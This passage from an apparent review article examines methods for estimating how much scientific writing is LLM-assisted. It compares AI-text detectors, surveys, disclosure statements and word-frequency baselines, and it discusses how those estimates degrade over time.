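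Elazar and Antoniak applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to their mixture-model estimates. They set p to the model's estimates for computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, which were 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for reviews, surveys and position papers. They set q to 1, assuming that the method missed nothing. They left the Pangram counts uncorrected because Pangram had flagged none of the earlier papers. But even when p is zero, the correction still divides the count by q. If Pangram caught 80% of assisted abstracts, its 23.3% for 2025 would correspond to a true share of 29%.

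### How often detectors are wrong about scientific text

Current detectors rarely flag scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. In Karr and colleagues' test, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 early abstracts, though the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* reports a larger test, covering ten journals published by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Their detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) submitted between 2021 and the third quarter of 2022, and 0.07% of methods sections.

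Detection rates vary much more. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, modify the early abstracts in three ways. They also ran both detectors on 336 unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% of these and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The last two columns show the share of assisted abstracts that these percentages would imply when divided by each detection rate.

| Kind of LLM help | Pangram detects | GPTZero detects | Implied share, Pangram | Implied share, GPTZero |
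|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% | 23% | 24% |
| Rewording, with the article as context | 80% | 45% | 19% | 20% |
| New abstract written from the article | 97% | 84% | 15% | 11% |

The two detectors give nearly the same share assuming authors mostly had LLMs reword their abstracts, but not assuming LLMs wrote the abstracts from scratch. This hints that rewording was more common, but sampling error could also explain the difference, because the shares are based on only 50 and 30 flagged abstracts. The detection rates may also be wrong for real papers, since authors used many models besides Gemini 3 Flash and the rewording prompts asked for prose that sounded more human.

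Earlier research found that detectors often mistook the writing of language learners for LLM text. *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of texts for testing detectors, includes essays chosen in response to that concern. Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers separately. Evanko and Di Natale do not divide their false positives by country, but their total of 40 limits how large the problem could be for cancer research. Even if all 40 wrongly flagged abstracts came from authors in non-English-speaking countries, and those authors wrote only a third of all submissions, their false-positive rate would be about 0.65%.

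Translation is a separate problem, because an author may write a paper in Chinese or Spanish and have an LLM translate it into English. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's intended scope. A low false-positive rate on English written by non-native speakers is therefore weak evidence of how many translated papers the detector would flag.

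### What detectors have found

The early studies that Holzwarth and colleagues list include one by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, who trained their own detector and estimated that LLMs were used in about 13% of arXiv and bioRxiv abstracts by August 2023. In another study, two commercial detectors gave estimates of 7% and 4% for abstracts of 2023 arXiv papers about language processing. Holzwarth and colleagues left out a third detector from that study because it reported high LLM use in papers from before 2022.

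More recent studies use newer detectors and count different things. Evanko and Di Natale measured the share of submitted abstracts that their detector flagged. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, identifies the detector as Pangram. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran another commercial detector, Originality.AI, on the main text of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. They counted an article if the detector gave at least a 50% probability that LLMs had generated more than 10% of its text.

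Two other studies count papers with at least one flagged passage. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (She) ran Pangram on full papers from 13 major journals. The sample numbered in the thousands, according to Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026). *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) split economics papers into 300-word windows and ran Pangram on each window.

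| Study | Texts | Flagged before ChatGPT | Latest share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Antoniak | arXiv computer science abstracts, without reviews | 0% | 23.3% (2025) |
| Evanko and Di Natale | Abstracts submitted to AACR journals | 0.22% | 23% (2024) |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Articles in *JAMA Network Open* | 0–2.2% a month | 11.3% (March 2025) |
| She | Full papers in 13 biomedical journals | Almost none | 12.4% (2025) |
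| Goldsmith-Pinkham | arXiv economics papers | Almost none | Almost 50% (reported September 2026) |

With Karr and colleagues' detection rates for Pangram, the Rogan–Gladen correction puts LLM use in the AACR abstracts at about 24% if authors had LLMs write whole abstracts and 36% if they had them reword existing ones. The share among published papers is probably lower, because editors rejected flagged manuscripts before peer review substantially more often than others, wherever the authors worked. The flagged share also varied within cancer research, from 12% at one journal to 33% at another.

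Checking many passages in a paper raises the risk of a false positive. A 12,000-word paper has 40 windows of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of human windows, nearly 8% of human papers would have at least one flagged window. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's data, Pangram flagged almost no papers from 2022, so false positives cannot explain much of the later rise. The National Bureau of Economic Research is a US organisation whose members are mostly established economists. About a quarter of its working papers had a flagged window, half the arXiv figure.

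Whole-paper labels can miss LLM use confined to one section. Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector Pangram on the full texts of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 58% of the full texts. Some authors probably used an LLM for the abstract and little else.

Wolfrath and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to measure the detection rate q on real papers. Fifteen articles disclosed that an LLM had helped with the writing, and the detector flagged six of them. With a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the 11.3% flagged for March 2025 implies a true share of 26%. But six out of 15 is compatible with detection rates from about 16% to 68%, which would put the true share between 15% and 67%. Those who disclosed LLM use may also have used it for less than a tenth of the text. Wolfrath and colleagues reasonably decided not to calibrate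 the detector on such a small group.

### What researchers report in surveys

Surveys don't require recognising LLM text, but their results depend on who answers and what the question covers. Holzwarth and colleagues compiled surveys that asked about uses likely to affect a manuscript's wording. The table shows a selection.

| Dates | Respondents | Use named in the question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
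| July–August 2023 | 2,165 PubMed authors | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers listed on Semantic Scholar | Fixing grammar or rephrasing | 50% |
| | | Drafting paragraphs from ideas | 21% |
| March–April 2024 | 1,043 researchers (Wiley) | Proofreading and editing | 38% |
| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers (*Nature*) | Editing a paper | 28% |
| | | Writing the first draft | 8% |
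| April–June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Revision and editing | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | 341–557 people in academia, healthcare and other fields (Wiley) | Writing assistance, such as copyediting and translation | Over 70% |

In surveys from roughly the same months of early 2024, the share of researchers who used LLMs for some form of editing ranged from 8% to 50%. Sampling error explains little of this range. The surveys had different groups of respondents, and "fixing grammar or rephrasing" covers more than "editing a paper". The rise from 38% to over 70% between two surveys by Wiley, an academic publisher, is hard to interpret because the later question included translation. *Nature* published its survey results in May 2025, but they describe habits a year earlier.

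Researchers who use LLMs may be more likely to answer a survey about LLMs. If half of all researchers use LLMs and users are twice as likely to respond as non-users, two thirds of the respondents will be users. A larger sample does not reduce this error. Under-reporting lowers the estimate instead, because some researchers hesitate to admit that an LLM helped with their writing. If a fifth of users denied it and 70% of respondents reported using LLMs, the true share among respondents would be 87.5%.

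Even an honest, representative survey would not measure the document share, because researchers who use LLMs for writing may not use them in every paper. If 70% of researchers use LLMs, but each does so for only half of their papers, the share of single-author papers with LLM help is 35%. Co-authorship raises the share. If five authors each write part of a paper, and each has an independent 20% chance of using an LLM, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Surveys also count each researcher once, while a collection of papers contains more work by prolific authors.

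### How often authors disclose LLM use

Disclosure statements concern particular papers, but they are far less common than other evidence suggests LLM use is. Liang and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen computer science papers posted on arXiv in February 2024 and found that only two disclosed using an LLM in the writing. The 95% interval for the disclosure rate is about 0.1% to 3.6%, far below any estimate of LLM use in that field. Gray cites a search of two large databases that found fewer than 500 papers acknowledging generative AI in all of 2023.

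He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 disclosures, about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. About 70% of the journals they studied had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. The estimated share of LLM text grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

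He and Bu conclude that for every paper that disclosed AI use in early 2025, about 40 showed statistical evidence of it. However, they calculated this ratio by dividing the share of text modified by LLMs (α) by the share of papers that disclosed AI use. If LLMs modified only a third of the text in assisted papers, there would be about 120 assisted papers for every disclosure.

Disclosure of AI use is becoming more common in medical preprints. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) used a program to search for declarations on medRxiv, a preprint server for the health sciences, and found them in 0.5% of preprints from 2023, 1.2% from 2024 and 3.6% from 2025. About 80% of the declarations it flagged were genuine, and it found about 82% of all genuine ones. These errors nearly cancel, so correcting for both lowers the 2025 figure to 3.5%.

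Asking authors about AI use when they submit a paper may produce more disclosures. The AACR requires authors to declare it at submission. *Nature* reported that 9% of the 7,177 manuscripts submitted in the first half of 2025 came with such a declaration, while Pangram flagged 36% of the abstracts. The gap was much larger in *JAMA Network Open*, where only 3.1% of the flagged articles contained a disclosure.

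A missing disclosure does not necessarily mean that an author broke a rule. Gray notes that the most widely accepted position exempts copyediting, which leaves authors to decide whether their use of an LLM went further. Authors may also fear harsher treatment from reviewers, as He and Bu suggest. Disclosure rates therefore reflect norms and incentives as well as LLM use, and give only a very low minimum for the document share.

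### Comparing these sources with word-based estimates

Detectors and word-based methods agree on several patterns. Both show almost no LLM text before ChatGPT and a large increase afterwards. In the AACR submissions from 2024, Pangram flagged 23% of abstracts but only 10% of methods sections, in line with the differences between sections that Liang and colleagues and Holzwarth and colleagues found. Authors in English-speaking countries were also less than half as likely as others to submit flagged text. This agreement is useful because the methods make different mistakes, but the methods are not fully independent, since both detectors in Karr and colleagues' data gave higher scores to abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary.

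The methods disagree about when LLM use grew fastest. Elazar and Antoniak's paper counts imply that the mixture model's estimate for computer science, excluding reviews, rose only from 17% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. The share that Pangram flagged at least tripled from about 6% in 2024, although their paper gives 23.3% for 2025 in one place and numbers that imply 19% in another. Goldsmith-Pinkham and She also found that flagged text became common only in 2025. The methods may disagree because authors first used LLMs for light editing, which changes word frequencies but often escapes detectors, and later had them write longer passages. Goldsmith-Pinkham links the surge in flagged text to AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

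The ranking of fields also differs between studies. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 24% of political science abstracts in Karr and colleagues' sample from 2023 to 2025, compared with 10% in computer science and 2% in chemistry. He and Bu's mixture-model estimates grew faster in the physical sciences, including computer science, than in the social sciences. Karr and colleagues had fewer than 100 abstracts per field, and He and Bu studied only leading journals, so the different samples may explain some of the disagreement.

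The levels differ most for full biomedical papers. For 2025, She found a flagged passage in 12.4% of papers, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM help in 77%. For both figures to be right in comparable samples, Pangram would have to have flagged a passage in about one in six assisted papers. That is possible if most authors used LLMs for light editing, but She's sample of major journals may also have contained less LLM use.

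Similar figures can be just as misleading when they measure different things. Holzwarth and colleagues consider their estimates consistent with Wiley's finding that over 70% of respondents used LLMs for writing assistance in mid-2025. But Wiley's figure is a share of people, while the 77% is the share of papers with any sign of LLM help.

The 18.9% and 23.3% that Elazar and Antoniak obtained for computer science in 2025 also fit very different situations. Suppose LLMs helped with 40% of abstracts and modified half of the text in each. The sentence share would be 20%, and a detector that caught 58% of the assisted abstracts would flag 23%. Both figures would be the same if LLMs helped with only 23% of abstracts but modified 87% of the text in each, and the detector caught every assisted abstract.

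## How long an estimate stays valid

Every method that counts words compares recent text with human text from the past. Liang and colleagues took their human word rates from 2020, and Holzwarth and colleagues extrapolated from 2018–2022 trends. Mixture models also depend on the output of particular LLMs, such as GPT-3.5. Both comparisons become less accurate over time because authors, LLMs and the scientific literature change. Some of these changes make the estimates too low and others too high.

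### Authors drop words that become known

In March and April 2024, several studies named words that suggested LLM use. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked those words month by month in 1.29 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and similar words became rarer from April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, and "is" and "are" kept falling.

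An earlier study attributed the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta think publicity explains it better, because a new model would have caused a later drop. They also note that "significant" is too common to arouse suspicion, and that the paper naming it had 11 citations by early 2025, compared with 87 and 58 for the two papers that named most of the falling words. The timing supports their explanation for the start of the decline, though newer models may have prolonged it.

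Users can easily make a language model use particular words less often. Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". All four words were rarer than in revisions made without that instruction, but they did not disappear.

Estimates are too low when authors delete words that LLMs overuse. Suppose human authors use a word in 1% of sentences and an LLM uses it in 5%, but authors delete it from 40% of the LLM sentences that contain it. Only 3% of the published LLM sentences then contain the word. If 20% of the text comes from the LLM, the word's overall rate is 1.4%, and the one-word formula gives an estimate of 10%.

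The error should be smaller for methods that use many words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,484 words in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. It found 796 words that surged after 2022 and only 71 that rose and then dropped, among them "delve", which peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The reversals were most pronounced in computer science. A short list of well-known marker words therefore gives poor estimates after early 2024, but most of the words that LLMs made more common had not declined by 2025.

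### Newer models favour other words

LLMs may start to overuse certain words at a late stage of training. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that model architecture, algorithms or training data cause the overuse of words like "delve". Their comparisons of models were consistent with preference training, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, playing a role. Their experiment with human participants gave less clear results. If this explanation is right, a company can change which words a model overuses whenever it repeats preference training.

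Lee measured such a change in Korean. GPT-4o mini (2024) and two models from 2026 each wrote 100 abstracts from the titles of 2019 articles. The table shows how many of these abstracts contained two common verbs, and how often the verbs appeared in real abstracts from 2026. The expected share is projected from the years before ChatGPT.

| | "Contribute" | "Suggest" |
|---|---|---|
| Real abstracts, expected share | 4.9% | 5.3% |
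| Real abstracts, observed share | 7.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 41% |

With GPT-4o mini as the reference, the one-word formula gives an LLM share of 4% for "contribute" and more than 100% for "suggest". With Claude Sonnet 5, it gives 19% and 45%. An outdated reference can therefore make the estimate too low for words that newer models use less often and too high for words they use more often. GPT-4o mini's abstracts were about a quarter shorter than real ones, which lowers its rates somewhat, but the gap for "contribute" is far too large for length to explain.

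The change does not seem specific to OpenAI. EXAONE 3.5, which the Korean company LG released in December 2024, used "contribute" in 72% of its abstracts. The share of real abstracts containing the word rose to 11.9% in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026. Lee concludes that the words a model favours depend more on its generation than on its maker, although the test covers only five models.

Some words have reversed direction. *Beyond Via* reports that "together" became much rarer in arXiv abstracts after ChatGPT's release and then rose rapidly, probably because older LLMs avoid it and newer ones favour it. In a mixture model whose LLM reference text comes from older models, the recent rise counts as evidence of human writing. The reversal also affects methods that don't use LLM reference texts. If human authors use a word in 2% of sentences, an old model in 1% and a new model in 3%, equal amounts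 of text from both models leave the overall rate at 2%, however much LLM text there is. "This" also fell and then rose, while "furthermore" rose sharply and later returned to near its earlier trend.

Other measurements show more continuity. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had several LLMs continue sentences from news articles and ranked words by how much each model overused them. In English, GPT-4.1 mini's ranking correlated at 0.86 to 0.96 with those of earlier GPT models, including GPT-3.5. It correlated at 0.85 with a Claude model's ranking and at only 0.46 with a Gemini model's.

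These results do not necessarily contradict Lee's. A ranking of more than a thousand words can stay similar overall while a few of the strongest markers change, and Juzek's GPT models all predate 2026. A mixture model that uses the full vocabulary should therefore stay valid longer than a list of markers. Its estimates may still be wrong if authors switch to another company's models.

### People adopt LLM vocabulary themselves

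People who read a lot of LLM text may start using the words that LLMs use unusually often. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* points out that a paper can then contain these words even if no LLM wrote them. A method with an old human baseline counts such writing as LLM text, so its estimates are too high.

In the earlier example, a word occurs in 1.0% of human sentences (p), 5% of LLM sentences (q) and 1.8% of sentences in the corpus (f), which gives an α of 20%. If human use has risen to 1.2%, the correct estimate is

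(1.8 − 1.2) / (5 − 1.2) ≈ 16%.

In general, if p′ is the new human rate, the old baseline makes the estimate too high by

(1 − α)(p′ − p) / (q − p),

where α is the true share. Like the false positives described earlier, this error shrinks as LLM use grows. If the true share were 80%, the same change in human use would add only one percentage point.

Speech provides some evidence of how much human word use has changed. For *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek collected 22.1 million words of mostly unscripted speech from 17 podcasts, most about science and technology. They compared episodes from before 2022 with the same number from 2023 to 2025. Of 34 words associated with LLMs, 20 occurred in the transcripts. The published frequencies imply that use of these words rose by a weighted average of about 16%. Use of 87 synonyms rose by about 2%, which was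 not statistically significant.

"Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 occurrences per million words, which was not statistically significant, while "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%. These changes are small compared with those in papers, where Kobak and colleagues found "delves" 28 times as common as projected. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the surge of such words in writing probably comes mostly from people using LLMs as tools.

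The podcasts do not show that LLMs changed how people speak. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because people were discussing the alignment of AI with human values. The mix of speakers also changed. Each podcast supplied the same number of episodes from each period, but episode lengths varied, so Lex Fridman's podcast made up 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards. Listeners and guests of such podcasts are also likely to encounter more LLM text than most people.

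Words that ChatGPT favours have also become more common in academic talks. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) compares presentations at ICML, a machine-learning conference, from 2024 with those from 2021 and 2022. The use of a group of these words rose by 5.8 standard deviations more than the average for comparable groups of words. In the abstracts of the same kind of papers, it rose by 3.4 standard deviations more than the average. However, speakers often prepare scripts and may have used an LLM to write them.

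Lee cites stronger evidence from Yakura and colleagues, who studied hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks. To estimate how often a word would have been used without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a comparison series that tracks the word's frequency before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the use of words such as "delve" rose abruptly above that estimate.

Holzwarth and colleagues believe that changes in human vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effects of LLM editing. The Korean abstracts from 2026 support this view: 7.3% of those with a rising marker also contained the plain verb for "take a look at", compared with 12.7% of the others. If people were picking up new words one at a time, there would be little reason for the old verb to be less common in the abstracts that contain the new words. The pattern fits LLMs changing the style of whole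 abstracts, although an author who has adopted the whole style could also produce it.

### Topics, formats and authors change

Word frequencies also change for reasons unrelated to LLMs. Miletić and Falk found that 13% of the words in their collection of language-processing papers had changed significantly in frequency since ChatGPT's release. To hold the topic constant, they compared older paragraphs with LLM-polished versions of the same paragraphs. From this comparison, they attributed part of the change to LLMs and part to new research topics. A new topic can raise or lower an estimate, depending on whether its vocabulary is closer to the LLM or the human reference text.

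Formatting can have large effects on the measurements. In Lee's first analysis, phrases such as "conclusion and suggestions" appeared to be 33 times as common as expected in a year before ChatGPT, because some journals had started printing section labels in their abstracts. Bekkerman and colleagues found a similar problem in biomedical full texts. These increasingly contain standard statements about licences and contributors, which made papers look more alike until the researchers removed 105 of the most common phrases.

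Paper length affects document shares because longer papers are more likely to contain a marker word. Bekkerman and colleagues found that papers grew especially fast in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and that computer science papers then stopped getting longer. A straight line fitted to 2018–2022 would extend some of this growth into later years. It would therefore predict too many human-written papers with markers, making the estimated document share too low.

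A growing share of papers from countries where marker words used to be rare also makes the estimate too low, while a growing share from English-speaking countries would make it too high.

### When most papers already contain a marker

As noted earlier for the United Kingdom, a baseline error matters most when almost every paper would contain a marker word anyway. In countries where most people are native English speakers, the share of papers with at least one of Holzwarth and colleagues' 251 marker words rose from 92% in 2022 to 96% in 2025. If human use had stayed at its 2022 level, the document share would be

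(96 − 92) / (100 − 92) = 50%.

The published estimate for the first group of countries is 37%, because the researchers extended the rising 2018–2022 trend. That estimate implies that about 93.7% of papers would have contained a marker without LLMs. A flat baseline gives an estimate about 13 percentage points higher, but because the percentages are rounded, it could be anything from about 40% to 59%. In the other countries, where the share of papers with a marker rose from 79% to 95%, a flat baseline gives 76%, which is 4 points above the published estimate of 72%.

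The trend implies that, without LLMs, 6.3% of papers in the first group would have had no marker. The observed figure was 4%, so the whole estimate depends on a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

A modest change in human writing could produce most of that difference. Suppose marker words are scattered at random across papers and people now use all of them 16% more often, as in the podcasts. The share of human papers without a marker then falls from 6.3% to about 4.1%. The estimate for English-speaking countries drops from 37% to about 3%, while the estimate for other countries drops only from 72% to about 63%. The real effect would be smaller because marker words tend to cluster in the same papers, and nobody has shown that scientists' own writing changed as much as podcast speech. Even so, the estimate for English-speaking countries is much less secure than its standard error of 3 points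 suggests.

The ceiling can also make the projection too high and the estimate too low. A share's growth has to slow as it approaches 100%, but a straight line keeps rising at the same rate. Using only rare marker words avoids the ceiling but misses many lightly edited papers.

### Why checks become harder

The tests described earlier all rely on text that people wrote before ChatGPT. Researchers cannot repeat them with ordinary papers from 2026, because they do not know which ones LLMs have altered. Anderson and colleagues studied unscripted speech for this reason.

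Using recent papers that a detector labels as human would bias the baseline, because a detector is more likely to flag human papers as LLM-written if they happen to use words LLMs favour. The remaining papers would contain too few of those words, so p would be too low and the estimated LLM share too high.

Tests on years before ChatGPT can at least measure ordinary drift over a longer period. In Lee's tests, which fitted trends to two years of data, the largest false gap for any single style word was 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points one year ahead and 6.3 points four years ahead. Counting only words at least 1.5 times as common as expected reduced the four-year gap to 2.2 points.

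The real gap for "suggest" in 2026 was 16.1 points, far above either figure. Other baselines hardly weaken this result. Kobak and colleagues' projection rule gave a largest gap of 16.8 points for 2026, and a flat baseline gave 19.5. Ordinary drift is therefore too small to explain a rise this large, but it might explain a difference of a few points between two fields or years.

Even if human word use keeps following a straight line, the projection becomes less certain every year. For the five-year line described earlier, the standard error grows from 1.9 times the typical scatter in 2025 to 2.2 times in 2026 and 3.3 times in 2030. A longer series from before ChatGPT would slow this growth, but it would not show how people write after years of reading LLM text, since no earlier period had anything comparable.

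### Refitting by period and model

The most direct remedy is to update the marker words and LLM reference texts regularly. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) selects marker words separately for each year and estimates that LLMs influenced 15.3% of civil engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. This avoids markers that authors or models no longer use. However, choosing the words with the largest gaps each year can pick words whose gaps are random errors, unless researchers split the journals as Lee did.

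*Beyond Via* refits a mixture of 11 models to arXiv abstracts over time. The share of text that resembles GPT-3.5's style first rises and then falls, as expected if authors switched to newer models. If GPT-3.5 were the only LLM in the mixture, such a switch could look like a decline in LLM use.

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) present a tool that could make refitting easier. They gave LLMs from six model families the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021 and had them write the rest. A program then compared their text with the human-written second halves and automatically listed the words each model overused. Researchers could repeat this for every new model, but they would need other prompts to estimate q, because few authors ask an LLM to finish half an abstract.

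Refitting helps only if the reference models and prompts resemble what authors use. The Korean word for "structural" rose from about 2% of abstracts in 2019 to 15% in 2026, but none of Lee's sixteen combinations of model and prompt produced it in more than 6%. Authors may use other models or prompts, or may have adopted the word themselves. Refitting also updates only the LLM side of the comparison, while the human baseline still comes from before ChatGPT.

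### Using words that LLMs avoid

Geng and Trotta recommend paying more attention to common words, including those that LLMs make rarer. Authors can easily delete "delve", but they are unlikely to notice that a text uses "is" too rarely. Gray makes a similar point, though his method cannot combine words that became rarer with words that became more common. Geng and Trotta's 2024 estimator and *Beyond Via* both use words that became rarer.

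These words are harder to evade, but estimates based on them are more sensitive to ordinary drift in human usage. In Geng and Trotta's earlier data, GPT-3.5's revisions reduced "is" from 2.01 to 1.73 occurrences per computer science abstract. If human authors began to use "is" 1% less often, the one-word formula would give an estimate of 7% LLM text for a corpus that contained none. For a marker with rates of 1% in human text and 5% in LLM text, the same 1% change in human use would shift the estimate by a quarter of a percentage point.

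Clear examples of falling words are also scarce in English. In *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025), Galpin, Anderson and Juzek identified 72 words that declined in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. Only 13 of them, including "important" and "clearly", were also rarer in abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten. Several had fluctuated for decades. Bekkerman and colleagues found more falling words, 199, in full papers, but only a quarter as many as surged. The remedy looks more promising in Korean, where the plain verb for "look into" fell to 24% of its expected frequency by 2026.

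### Separate baselines and recorded writing

Three studies account for changes in who publishes. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* uses a separate baseline for each combination of country and field. Lee keeps only journals that published at least five abstracts both before ChatGPT and in the year under study, which removes the effect of journals entering or leaving the database. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* follows the same authors over time. All three approaches make comparisons fairer, but none can separate LLM text from changes in how the same people write.

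That requires recent text whose origin researchers know. Authors could agree to let software record which sentences they typed, which an LLM produced and how they edited the LLM's output. These records would provide current values of p and q for the models and prompts that authors actually use. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar study for speech, which they expect to be extremely difficult. It would follow people over several years and document their use of AI, exposure to its language and choice of words.

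The astronomy study described earlier comes closest among the prevalence estimates, because it calibrates its marker words on papers whose authors declared LLM use. These declarations help show how current LLM-assisted papers read, but they do not identify the modified sentences, and authors who declare may differ from those who do not. The study still has to project human word use from earlier years.

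A recorded sample would not need to be very large. Measuring a human rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 independent sentences, or roughly 4,800 abstracts. Combining many words would reduce the number of sentences needed, while similarities between sentences by the same author would increase it. It would be harder to recruit authors from enough fields and countries, and to make sure they write as usual when they know software is recording them.
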